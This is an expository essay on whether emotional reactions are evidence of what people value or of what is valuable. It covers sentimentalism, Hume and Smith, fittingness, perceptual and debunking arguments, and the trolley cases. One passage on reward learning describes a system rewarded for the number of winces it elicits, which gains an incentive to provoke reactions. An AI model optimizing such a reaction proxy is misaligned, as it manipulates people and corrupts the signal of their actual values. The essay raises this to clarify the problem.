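# Should emotional reactions count as evidence about human values?

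## What does it mean to treat an emotion as evidence of a value?

People treat emotional reactions, such as a smile or a wince, as evidence either of what a person cares about or of what is worth caring about. Philosophers have disagreed about the second reading since the British debates of the early eighteenth century. Moral sentimentalists give emotions and desires a leading role in morality. Some of them, called epistemic sentimentalists, think suitable emotions can justify beliefs about what is good or bad. Moral rationalists think moral knowledge comes from reasoning or understanding and does not depend on emotion. Some of them also use debunking arguments, which cast doubt on a judgement by pointing to what causes it. Engineers have taken up the subject more recently, because computers can record a face or a pulse and adjust what they do in response.

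The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal about J., a handyman in a small French seaside town. A neighbour whom J. barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof. J. went over and worked from morning until late evening, doing nearly the whole job himself. The work would normally have cost over 600 euros, but J. asked for no money. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband, and they offered J. nothing. A few days later the neighbour mentioned a scuba diving course that cost about 150 euros and said how much fun it would be to do together. J. said he would love to go but could not afford it, and the neighbour went alone.

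Most people who hear this feel some resentment towards the neighbour and also think that he behaved badly. Suppose an observer sees only that one listener winces at the last line. The observer might conclude that she is annoyed, that she minds when people accept favours and return none, or that the neighbour did in fact wrong J. Each of these conclusions needs a premise that the previous one doesn't. She may also have winced because she once fitted a skylight for free herself, or because her tea is too hot. And she is reacting to J.'s side of the story, including the claim that the neighbour could barely hold a hammer.

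### The parts of an emotion

A wince is only one part of an emotion. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, defines an emotion as an episode of coordinated change in most or all of five bodily and mental systems, which begins when someone evaluates an event as relevant to their major concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear into similar components and adds the narrowing of attention.

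| Part | In fear of a bear | How an observer can get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal of the situation | Taking the bear to be dangerous | Questions, or inference from the situation |
| Bodily change | Faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure | Sensors on the body |
| Urge to act | A tendency to flee | Watching what the person starts to do |
| Expression | Raised upper eyelids, dropped jaw, stretched lips | Camera or microphone |
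| Feeling | The unpleasantness of being afraid | Asking |

No single instrument measures every component in the table. Scherer thought that fully measuring an emotion would mean measuring all its components together, which he noted nobody had ever done. He saw no objective way to measure the feeling itself. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* similarly matches self-report to the experience, physiological measures to basic dimensions such as arousal, and facial movement to outward behaviour. Even a good sensor may not show which emotion a person is having. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that fear and anger produce the same visceral reactions, and later research has not fully settled whether each emotion has its own bodily profile.

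The appraisal matters most for questions of value, and a camera cannot record it. Philosophers describe each type of emotion as presenting its object in a particular way. Fear presents it as dangerous, anger as a slight, and sadness as a loss. An emotion is fitting when its object really has that feature. The listener's anger at the neighbour is fitting if he did slight J., whether or not her face shows it. People do not always believe their own appraisals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "recalcitrant" emotions, such as fear of something the person judges to be harmless. An observer who takes that fear as the person's opinion is wrong about what the person believes, whether or not the danger is real.

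Emotions and values also differ in how long they last. Scherer separates emotions, which are intense and short, from attitudes, which are enduring dispositions towards a thing or person, and he lists valuing with the attitudes. Someone can value honesty for forty years and have an emotion about it on a few dozen occasions. Inferring a value from a wince therefore means inferring something lasting from a brief episode. Scherer's definition gives some reason to think this inference is sound, since people do not generally get emotional about things they do not care about. But it supports only the claim that something about the story matters to the listener, and an observer still can't tell which thing.

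### Three things "value" can mean

A person's "values" may mean what that person wants now, what they would reflectively endorse (still stand by after informed and calm thought), or what is in fact good, whatever anybody wants or endorses. "Good" here covers both what makes a life go well for the person living it and what is morally right, and these can conflict. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that stealing may be in my interest although I am not entitled to steal.

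An emotional reaction can be evidence of what someone wants at the moment without being evidence of what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a mother who forbids her adolescent son to go to a nightclub. Furious, he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. His fury is strong evidence that he wants to do this at that moment, but no evidence that he would be better off for doing it, and no one would expect him to endorse the wish once he had calmed down.

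The same entry describes another case, in which what someone wants now may differ from what he would endorse on reflection. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, and he stays. If he looks content at the prospect of staying, his contentment shows what he wants, but it can hardly show what he would choose if he had tried gardening. Gabriel makes a related point, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. If such people seem calm, that is weak evidence that their lives are good.

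It is harder to say whether what a person endorses on reflection can differ from what is good for her. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, who develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her, provided she is informed and not suffering from some neurosis. Others think the aim is worthless however long she reflects. The first group will treat evidence of what she endorses as evidence of what is good for her, but the second will want to know more.

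For hedonists, a person's well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, so a pleasant feeling is itself good for that person rather than evidence of something else that is. A smile is still only evidence of the feeling. A hedonist who cares about the whole of a life must also consider how today's pleasure will affect next year's. The usual test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would supply any experience a person liked, such as that of writing a great novel. For people who would refuse to plug in, feeling that they had written the novel is not enough, because they want to actually write it.

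Gabriel makes similar distinctions for artificial intelligence, where a designer has to decide whether a system should follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. He argues that data about what people do or believe cannot settle what a system ought to do, however much of it there is, because people can be mistaken. The data can still be useful, but anyone who infers what is good from a reaction needs to justify the inference.

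### How strong is the evidence?

An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the rival. The likelihood ratio, which is one of these probabilities divided by the other, measures how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the formal statement. For the listener, with invented numbers:

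P(wince, if she minds unreturned favours) = 0.6  
P(wince, if she does not mind them) = 0.2

The ratio is 3. An observer who started with odds of four to one that she does not mind should now put them at four to three, which raises the probability that she minds from 20 to about 43 per cent. The wince is substantial evidence that she minds, but it is still more likely that she does not. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the listener rarely winces, and the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, a wince is equally strong evidence. A polite smile that she gives to every story is no evidence either way, however reliably a camera detects it.

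To use the same wince as evidence that the neighbour acted wrongly, the observer needs to know how probable her wince is if he did wrong and how probable it is if he did not. If she winces whenever a likeable person comes out of a deal worse off, fairly or unfairly, those two probabilities may be nearly equal. In that case her wince is poor evidence that he acted wrongly, even though it is good evidence about what she values. This is why the questions of what a person values and what is good need separate answers even when the data are identical.

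The numbers about the neighbour are also much harder to estimate. An observer can check a guess about what the listener minds against what she later says and does. To check how well her winces track wrongdoing, the observer would need a list of acts that are in fact wrong, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about the list. Statisticians known as likelihoodists would not assign a number at all, because they accept a likelihood only where the hypothesis itself fixes a precise probability for the data, and "the neighbour acted wrongly" does not determine how often she would wince. The classical school of R. A. Fisher, and of Neyman and Pearson, rejects the likelihood account of evidence altogether. An observer willing to use personal estimates can still proceed, but those estimates will be rough.

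How much a reaction counts as evidence also depends on its cause. An integral emotion is caused by the thing being judged, while an incidental emotion has some other cause but is present during the judgement. For someone choosing between investments, fear of losing the money is integral, and fear about a speech they have to give is incidental (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014, *Emotion and Decision Making*). The distinction applies to affect generally, which means any feeling, including moods. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives mood as its example of incidental affect.

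Suppose the drains in the room smell, and the smell alone would make any listener wince half the time. If the smell and the story act independently, the probability of a wince rises to 0.8 for a listener who minds unreturned favours and to 0.6 for one who does not. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.3. Asking the listener why she winced may not help much, because incidental emotions typically carry over into judgements without the person's awareness, as Lerner and colleagues report.

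An integral emotion can mislead too. Lerner and colleagues mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. Their fear is about flying itself, so it shows an observer what they want to avoid, but it is a bad guide to which journey is more dangerous.

### Learning from a reaction and producing one

In machine learning, reward is the number that engineers train a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, the method Gabriel focuses on, the system learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Somebody has to decide what the reward should measure, and that is hard to write down for anything people care about. Reward learning is the attempt to estimate the reward from human behaviour or reactions instead.

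Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer from behaviour a reward that would make the behaviour the best available choice, but many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. J.'s day on the roof makes sense if he loves carpentry, and also if he wanted a friend or expected a favour. Researchers call this problem degeneracy, and they cannot resolve it without assumptions, often controversial ones, about how rational people are. An emotional reaction might add information that the behaviour leaves out. J.'s face when he heard that his neighbour had gone diving alone would help show whether he worked on the roof because he loves carpentry or because he hoped for something in return.

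The signals can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is deliberate, such as a rating, a choice or an instruction. Implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or a brain response, is not meant to instruct the system. Implicit signals take no effort from the person, and a system can collect them continuously. But people have at least a moment to consider a rating before they give it, whereas they wince without deciding to. Explicit feedback is therefore likely to be somewhat closer to what people would endorse, though not reliably. Clicking a link is a choice, for example, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the click may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values.

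Estimating something from a reaction is different from trying to produce the reaction, but the two are easy to confuse because both start with the same measurement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this distinction for preferences. It argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things and can serve as proxies for values, but should not be the target. Reactions should likewise be used as evidence of values and not as the target.

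Suppose two people tell the story of the skylight. One wants to find out whether her listeners mind unreturned favours, so she tells it plainly and watches their faces. The other wants his listeners to wince, so he dwells on the lunch and, if that works, adds a dessert that J. wasn't offered either. Before long almost everyone winces, including people who don't much mind about favours, so a wince no longer helps to distinguish those who mind from those who don't. A designer who wants to learn what people value, but sets a system's reward equal to the number of winces it gets, gives the system the second storyteller's incentive.

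## Why think emotions give knowledge of what is valuable?

The storyteller who watches her listeners' faces learns at best what bothers them. Epistemic sentimentalists think the listeners can also learn from their own emotions. On their view, a listener who feels angry at the neighbour may come to know, partly through her anger, that he treated J. badly.

The claim that emotions give knowledge of what is valuable is one of four called sentimentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by the question each one answers.

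| Kind of sentimentalism | What its supporters think about the neighbour |
|---|---|
| Explanatory | Listeners think he acted wrongly because of what they feel |
| Judgement | To think he acted wrongly is to have a feeling or similar attitude towards what he did, or a belief about such feelings |
| Metaphysical | If he did act wrongly, that fact depends in some way on people's feelings |
| Epistemic | Suitable feelings help to justify the belief that he acted wrongly |

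In principle, a person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Sabine Roeser, for example, thinks moral emotions let people grasp moral facts that do not depend on feelings, so she accepts the epistemic claim but not the metaphysical one. Someone who accepts the explanatory claim but rejects the epistemic one is a sceptic, because she thinks our moral beliefs come from feelings that do not justify them. So an experiment showing that feelings cause moral judgements cannot settle whether those judgements amount to knowledge.

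If emotions determine what is valuable, it is easier to believe that they also give us knowledge of it. For example, if people's fear determines what counts as fearsome, their fear cannot always be mistaken. Szigeti (2021), in *Emotions as indeterminate justifiers*, argues that the metaphysical claim even entails the epistemic one, although he rejects both for most values. A sentimentalist who thinks values exist independently of feelings has to explain why emotions should be a good way to detect them.

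One reason to think emotions give knowledge of what is valuable is that justification has to stop somewhere. David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy so that he can work, he works for money, and he wants money because it brings him pleasure. He can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, takes from this passage the idea that moral justification ends in an emotional response. Intuitionists think it ends instead in propositions that anyone who understands them can see to be true. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, argues that beliefs about value need something like data, and that emotions could supply it without any special faculty of rational intuition. He also points out that people sometimes realise what they have done only when they feel remorse.

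### How Hume and Smith corrected first reactions

Hume thought moral approval was a particular kind of pleasure, which people feel when they consider someone's character without regard to their own interests. He thought this pleasure came from sympathy, by which he meant sharing what others feel. A generous woman pleases the people around her, and when we think about her, we share their pleasure.

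Hume saw that sympathy alone could not explain why we approve of people's characters. Sympathy is strongest for people who are close to us or like us, yet we can approve of the virtues of strangers and even of enemies. We also approve of what he called "virtue in rags". An honest and generous man in prison can't help anyone, so he gives nobody any pleasure for us to share, but we don't think worse of his character. Hume concluded that people correct their first responses, because otherwise they keep contradicting one another in conversation. J.'s friends and the neighbour's friends could argue about the skylight for ever if each side only reported how it felt. To agree, they have to take up a "common point of view", which means setting aside their interests, moods and friendships and considering how a man with the neighbour's character affects the people who deal with him.

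Adam Smith thought instead that we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's place and comparing what we would feel there with what we take that person to feel. On his view, J.'s resentment is proper if an impartial and well-informed spectator would share it. The spectator would also have to imagine being the neighbour, and would want to know things that J. may have left out, such as whether the neighbour knew that J. hoped for something in return. Smith thought people apply the same test to their own feelings. They want others to sympathise with them, so they try to calm their passions to a level a spectator could share.

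Neither philosopher, then, would have treated a listener's first wince as a judgment of the neighbour. Hume thought people usually had to reason a good deal first, to get the facts and distinctions right, though the judgment itself still came from sentiment.

Francis Hutcheson, an earlier sentimentalist, compared the moral sense to a sick man's palate, which may dislike good food. If the moral sense can go wrong in the same way, it seems that we must know by reason what is good before we can tell which feelings to trust. Hutcheson replied that people ultimately correct mistakes about colour by finding out which conditions are good for seeing colours and then looking again, rather than by reasoning.

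Daylight is better than candlelight for judging colours because it helps people see the colour a thing already has. David Enoch has objected that if people's responses settle what is right, as metaphysical sentimentalists think, there is no prior fact for an impartial response to capture more accurately, so it is unclear why we should prefer it to a partial one. Sentimentalists can answer, with Hume, that people will keep disagreeing unless they correct their responses. That is a good reason to adopt a shared standpoint, but it makes the verdicts from that standpoint true only if moral truth is nothing more than what people would feel there, which moral realists deny.

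### When an emotion fits

Even an impartial person can have an emotion that does not fit its object. Many sentimentalists define values in terms of fittingness. On a fitting-attitude account, something is shameful if and only if shame is a fitting response to it, and a person is admirable if and only if admiration is a fitting response to them. Emotions can therefore be mistaken, as when someone admires a person who is not admirable.

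The account has a problem if "fitting" just means that there is good reason to have the emotion. Suppose an evil demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it for making the threat. You have a good reason to admire the demon, but the demon is not admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson answer this by looking at how each emotion presents its object. The right kind of reason for an emotion bears on whether the object has the features the emotion presents it as having. The demon's threat has no bearing on whether the demon has any quality worth admiring. Their own example is envy, which presents a rival in a negative light, as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets a promotion that you wanted, and it is worth having, your envy may well be fitting. It may also be unkind to the colleague and make you miserable.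 Those are reasons to try not to feel it, but they do not make the promotion less desirable.

An emotion therefore supports only the judgement that matches how it presents its object. If you envy a colleague's promotion, your envy is some evidence that the promotion is worth having, but not that the colleague deserves to lose it. If a demon threatens people into admiring it, their admiration is no evidence of what the demon is like. They would admire it whatever it was like, so their admiration is about equally likely whether or not the demon is admirable (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

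Philosophers who agree on all this still disagree about whether value depends on fitting emotion. Standard fitting-attitude theorists think a person is admirable because admiration fits. Christine Tappolet thinks that, if anything, admiration is correct because the person is admirable. On her view, emotions are a way of finding out about values and do not create them.

### The argument from perception

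A theory of fittingness says what it takes for an emotion to be right. It does not follow that having the emotion gives anyone a reason to believe anything. The most popular argument that it does compares emotions with perception:

1. An emotion presents its object as having a certain value, in something like the way that seeing a wall presents it as white.
2. If something appears to be so, the person to whom it appears has some justification for believing it, unless she has good reason to doubt the appearance.
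3. So an emotion gives the person who has it some justification for believing that its object has that value, unless she has good reason to doubt the emotion.

To support the first step, Kauppinen starts from a well-known illusion in which two squares on a checkerboard look like different shades of grey although they are the same. They still look different to someone who knows this, so how things appear is not the same as what one believes. Recalcitrant fear is similar, since it persists in someone who believes there is no danger. Kauppinen uses an example from Uriah Kriegel to answer the natural objection that the fear is only a churning stomach with a separate thought about danger attached. Kriegel describes experiencing the loss of his grandfather in the grief itself, rather than having bodily sensations alongside an unfelt recognition that he had lost someone.

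The second step is the general view that an experience gives you some evidence for something when it presents that thing as real. If you are walking in the woods and vividly seem to see a bear, it is reasonable to give some credence to there being one. Wishing for a bear or imagining one doesn't justify this, because neither presents the bear as really there.

Kauppinen thinks a negative feeling makes something appear morally wrong only when the person also expects others to share the feeling. He resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to blame the driver, and he would be inclined to blame anyone who didn't. He accepts that people have good reason to doubt many of their moral feelings, which can be partial or depend on mood or on how someone describes the case. Taking up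 Hume's common point of view removes these grounds for doubt, so the argument works best for feelings that someone has already corrected in this way.

Sentimentalists disagree about why an emotion should justify a belief. Some point to how the emotion feels, and others to its reliability, meaning that it is right more often than not. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that reliability is not enough. A clairvoyant whose hunches happen to come true, though he has no idea why, does not seem justified in believing them, and the same goes for someone whose emotions merely happen to be accurate. She thinks the justification comes from learned emotional competence. It therefore matters how people learn their emotional responses, which Peter Railton has written about.

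### Emotions that persist against one's judgement

A climber in a secure harness may be terrified of falling even though she knows she won't. In an earlier paper, Szigeti argued that if people can rightly overrule their emotions like this, emotions can hardly be the final authority on value. Milona, in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, replies that the same argument would disqualify eyesight. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to people who have measured them. But our knowledge of their lengths still depends on perception, because measuring them requires looking at a ruler.

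Milona thinks people overrule one emotion by relying on others. For example, a man strolling on a cycle path gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move. He then realises that the cyclist was looking out for people's safety, which he believes is a good thing, and he judges his anger mistaken. No emotion at that moment supports his belief about safety, but Milona suggests that the belief rests on emotional responses to many earlier cases. A rationalist will say that the man simply understands why safety matters. Milona's account shows that sentimentalists can describe the case without contradicting themselves, but the case doesn't show that their description is right.

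Another difference is that we tend to find the climber's fear slightly irrational, but not the way the lines look. Kauppinen suggests that this is because emotions are more open to rational influence than perceptions are. If so, they should improve with information, and Milona argues that they do. Someone frightened by rustling in the bushes usually calms down on learning that it was the wind. Milona compares emotions to a guard dog rather than a smoke alarm that keeps ringing after the cook has everything under control. Fear that persists after a closer look is therefore better evidence of danger than the initial fear.

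### Brady's objections

Michael Brady argues in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that the comparison between emotion and perception fails when people have to defend their beliefs. If you tell me you see a dog outside, I am unlikely to ask why, but I could reasonably ask why you are afraid of it. And if I ask why you think a bridge is dangerous, "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer, and people cite things like rotten planks instead.

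Cowan accepts these observations but argues that sentimentalists can accept them too. He imagines James, who tells colleagues at a Christmas party intimate details about his partner and is then overcome with guilt. The guilt depends on his belief that he revealed the secrets. If he had no good reason to believe that, his guilt could not justify him in thinking he had done wrong. But if he does have good reason, Cowan argues, his guilt can justify the belief that he acted wrongly without a further premise such as "it is wrong to betray a confidence". When someone asks James why he thinks he did wrong, he naturally mentions the secrets, because his guilt justifies that belief only if he has good reason to think he revealed them. He may be unable to explain why revealing them was wrong without arguing in a circle, but people also struggle to justify their belief that 2 + 2 = 4, and that doesn't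 make the belief unjustified.

Cowan admits that this is epistemic sentimentalism only in a loose sense, because emotions no longer justify beliefs by themselves. He also concedes, in a footnote, that a calm judgement might arise from the same facts and background commitments just as well as an emotion does, unless the way emotions feel makes a difference. This is a large concession, because if James could have reached the same belief with the same justification by thinking about his partner's trust, his guilt was useful but not necessary.

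Brady's other objection is that emotions would justify themselves. Suppose, as fitting-attitude theorists think, that for a bull to be dangerous is for it to merit fear. Then if my fear is evidence that the bull is dangerous, it is also evidence that the bull merits fear, and so it supports itself. Mitchell (2017), in *The epistemology of emotional experience*, defends the perceptual view against Brady. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that the evidence of danger is the threat the bull poses, and that fear helps the frightened person appreciate that this threat is a reason for fear. The bull may pose no threat, so the fear does not guarantee its own correctness. Cowan answers that an emotion can justify a belief without adding to its own justification, just as a judge in a just legal system can sentence other people but not herself.

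Cowan's examples show only that such an arrangement is possible. But the objection looks less serious in terms of likelihoods. A thermometer's reading of 20 degrees is evidence that 20 is the correct reading if the thermometer usually reads 20 when the temperature is 20 and not otherwise. Similarly, fear is evidence that fear is fitting if people feel it more often when it is fitting than when it isn't. The circle becomes a problem only when the only way to check this is to consult more fear. We can check fear of bulls against the injuries bulls cause, but we have no agreed list of wrongs to check indignation against.

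### Dependence on what one already wants

I am sad that you broke an old vase only if I wanted to keep it. In other cases, an appearance influenced by desire in this way does not count as evidence. For example, an inexperienced gold prospector might want gold so badly that a yellowish pebble looks to him like a nugget. Most philosophers who discuss the case think he is not justified in believing that it is a nugget. So it is unclear why my sadness should justify me in believing that the broken vase is a real loss.

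The natural reply is that the desire behind the emotion must be good, as the wish not to be eaten by a wolf presumably is. But sentimentalists then need a way to tell which desires are good. If they appeal to emotions again, their reasoning is circular, and if they appeal to anything else, emotions are no longer the foundation. Bennett Helm avoids this dilemma by giving up foundations and holding that emotions, desires and judgements support one another as a whole. The dilemma is harder to answer than Brady's objections, at least for anyone who wants emotions to be the ultimate source of knowledge about value.

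The same dependence makes my sadness good evidence that I cared about the vase.

### Are emotions too vague to settle anything?

Szigeti grants that emotions detect something, but he thinks they do so too roughly. Fear of big hairy spiders may be fitting in the sense that they are threatening, but many of them are harmless. People usually care more about whether a spider is dangerous, and they have to find that out in some other way. He thinks the same is true of resentment and blame. Philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame for something they could not have avoided, or for adding imperceptibly to a harm that many others are also causing. He argues that studying when people feel resentment won't settle these questions, because resentment does not distinguish finely enough. He compares it to the way Japanese speakers without training hear a single consonant where English has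 both "l" and "r".

D'Arms and Jacobson respond to the case of fear by denying that anyone can say what danger is without mentioning fear. They argue that every attempt meets counterexamples, and that the only thing all dangerous things have in common is that they merit fear. On the case of blame, David Shoemaker responds that if resentment is fitting both towards people who could have done otherwise and towards people who could not, then blameworthiness has more aspects than philosophers had supposed. Szigeti answers that, in that case, someone who learns that her resentment is fitting has not learned very much, because she still doesn't know whether the person could have done otherwise, which may be what she wanted to know.

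Sometimes people feel little or nothing about a serious wrong. Szigeti gives the example of pollution, whose many contributors each tend to feel no guilt. Milona accepts this and says that people can know about values they don't feel, just as they know about protons without seeing any. He sketches how this might work. Emotions teach us what is good or bad for people. We combine this with the conceptual truth, if it is one, that morality demands unselfish concern for everyone's welfare, and conclude that polluting is very wrong. He admits that the details are missing, and the sketch relies heavily on something that looks like reasoning. In the meantime, an observer should not infer from the polluters' calm that they are doing nothing wrong.

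Szigeti still counts emotions as some evidence of value, and he compares them to prices. More expensive products tend to be better, so a shopper in a hurry has some reason to pick the most expensive one, but the price alone does not establish that it is the best. Similarly, fear is some reason to believe that a dog is dangerous, and guilt is some reason to believe that one has done wrong. Kauppinen agrees with him on this. Unlike the more ambitious sentimentalists, Szigeti thinks that there are other ways to learn what is valuable, and that emotions are usually not enough without them.

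### Emotions as a reason to look further

Brady has a different proposal about what emotions are for. Fear and anger hold people's attention on their object while they look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is right. According to the review of *Emotional Insight* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brady thinks this search is part of the nature of emotion, and that frightened people in normal conditions do not simply infer from their fear that they are in danger. On his account, a listener's anger about the skylight is valuable because it keeps her thinking about the lunch and the diving course until she understands what, if anything, was wrong with them. The reasons her anger leads her to find will justify her belief.

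Milona doubts that emotions prompt reflection by their nature. Anger tends to lead to retaliation, and fear to fighting or running away. Animals have emotions but never ask whether they are accurate. He agrees that emotions focus attention, but thinks this leads to reflection only in people who are already careful. Another review, *Emotional Insight by Michael S. Brady*, makes a similar objection. If other mental states turn the attention into understanding, the understanding may be due to them, and emotions on their own could be useless or harmful. Both objections seem right about anger, since an angry listener may just as easily spend the evening collecting more grievances against the neighbour. But Brady's proposal can still be useful as advice, because a strong reaction is a good place to start asking questions, whether or not the person would have asked them unprompted.

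### Relying on other people's emotions

All these arguments concern the person who has the emotion. Seeing a listener wince does not make the neighbour's conduct appear wrong to an observer. The observer may still come to know that it is wrong, but he has to trust the listener's reaction, just as a colour-blind man has to trust his friend's eyesight to know that a cushion is red.

Many philosophers are uneasy about moral beliefs that people acquire by taking someone else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two cases. Nina asks a specialist whether the law lets her deduct expenses for charitable work from her taxes, and believes the answer. Aleksi asks a wise friend whether it is wrong to mislead people by leaving out unfavourable details, and believes her answer. Nobody objects to what Nina does, but something seems amiss with Aleksi, even if his friend is right and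 he has every reason to trust her. Laura Callahan argues that he may know such omissions are wrong without understanding why. She thinks that understanding includes suitable feelings and motives as well as a grasp of the reasons, and that relying on someone else discourages people from developing them.

The unease does not extend to ordinary facts that bear on a moral question. Someone who gives up eating fish after hearing that fish feel pain has done nothing odd. An observer can likewise learn from people's winces that an action hurts or angers them, and then consider for himself whether it is wrong.

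## Why do rationalists distrust emotional reactions?

Moral rationalists think people learn much the same kind of thing from their own feelings as from other people's. Someone who notices that she is angry at a neighbour has learned something about herself, but she still needs some other reason to believe that he acted wrongly.

### How reason might supply moral knowledge

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone tells people what morality requires. *Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann, 2018) gives a well-known version of Kant's fundamental principle, the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the personal rule behind an action. The neighbour's maxim might be to accept help whenever someone offers it and never to help anyone in return. Since he will need help again, he cannot consistently want everyone to follow that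 rule. The test does not depend on anyone's feelings. Kant even denied that a kind act has moral worth if the person does it from sympathy, without regard to duty.

Many later rationalists are intuitionists, who think people can know some moral truths without argument. Like the sentimentalists who compare emotion to perception, Michael Huemer thinks appearances can justify beliefs, but he thinks the appearances that count in ethics are intellectual. Punishing someone for a crime he did not commit seems unjust in roughly the way it seems impossible for something to be red all over and green all over at once, and you can see both without feeling anything in particular.

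Robert Audi calls a moral principle self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. He builds on W. D. Ross, who listed basic duties such as keeping promises and repaying kindness. A self-evident principle doesn't have to be obvious. It may take years to understand adequately, and someone can understand it without believing it.

Sentimentalists can ask how Huemer knows that his intuitions are not feelings. Hume warned that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. So besides describing how reason could give us moral knowledge, rationalists have to show that emotions are a worse guide than the intuitions they themselves rely on.

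### The dispute over repugnance

Rationalists have attacked disgust more often than any other emotion. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning in an essay called "The Wisdom of Repugnance". He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thought that in the most important cases, revulsion expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. He doubted that anyone could give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, but he did not think this was a reason to distrust the horror.

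Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust is an especially bad guide. People who are angry at someone believe he has done harm, and they can discuss whether he did. Disgust instead involves seeing its object as contaminating, and Nussbaum traces it to a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies. People have repeatedly directed disgust at Jews, women and gay men in order to treat them as inferior.

Daniel Kelly instead appeals to evolution, arguing that disgust first protected people from poisons and parasites and only later began to help enforce social rules and group boundaries. Because eating infected meat could kill our ancestors, while refusing safe meat lost them only a meal, they did better if they felt disgust at many harmless things as well. Kelly concludes that disgust should carry no weight in justifying a moral judgement.

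Kelly's point about false alarms is the stronger of the two arguments. If people often feel disgust at harmless acts, their disgust is weak evidence that an act is harmful, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nussbaum's history shows that disgust has led to terrible harm, but anger has also led people to persecute minorities. Neither argument extends to every emotion, and Nussbaum does not intend hers to, since she thinks anger at real wrongs has a legitimate place in the law.

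Incest also provides an example of a debunking argument. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2010) discusses a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. He suggests that people recoil from incest because, among our ancestors, the children of close relatives were more likely to have genetic diseases. If the couple have made sure that they cannot have children, that danger is absent, so Greene sees no reason to give the revulsion any moral weight.

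Greene's reasoning relies on "explaining away", in which finding one cause of an observation makes the observation weaker evidence for another cause. If the danger to children is enough to explain why people recoil, their recoiling is weaker evidence that what the couple are doing is wrong for some other reason. Greene accepts that there might still be such a reason.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the evolutionary explanation of our revulsion makes no difference. If we can find a good reason to condemn the couple, such as the damage incest does to important social boundaries, the explanation does not refute it. If we cannot find one, we should probably stop condemning them, wherever our revulsion came from. This seems right for a rationalist, who never counted the revulsion as a reason. But Kass did, and so do sentimentalists who think an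 emotion gives some justification unless there is good reason to doubt it. The evolutionary explanation matters to them because, if true, it is a reason to doubt the revulsion.

### Two runaway trolleys

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used a debunking argument against a much larger group of moral judgements. Consequentialists think only the consequences of an action ultimately matter. Deontologists, including Kant, think people also have rights and duties, which can make it wrong to do what would have the best results. Singer and Greene argue we should distrust the intuitions that favour deontology, and their main evidence comes from two imaginary cases.

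In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can save them only by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, killing him. Most people think it is acceptable to turn the trolley but wrong to push the stranger, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

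Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify treating the cases differently, such as that you may not use a person as a means to save others. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is merely in the way. Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this principle by imagining a side track that loops back towards the five, so that turning the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person. Turning it would then use that person as a means, yet most people still think it is acceptable.

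Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul*, offers a psychological explanation instead. He thinks people have an alarm-like emotional response to the idea of pushing someone to his death, and little or no such response to the idea of hitting a switch. Without the alarm, they weigh up the costs and benefits. From this explanation, he and Singer argue roughly as follows:

1. The thought of pushing the stranger sets off a strong emotional response, which leads people to judge that pushing is wrong.
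2. People respond in this way because pushing is a close-up, physical way to harm someone.
3. Whether a harm is close-up and physical makes no difference to whether it is wrong.
4. So the judgement that pushing is wrong depends on something morally irrelevant, and we have reason to distrust it.
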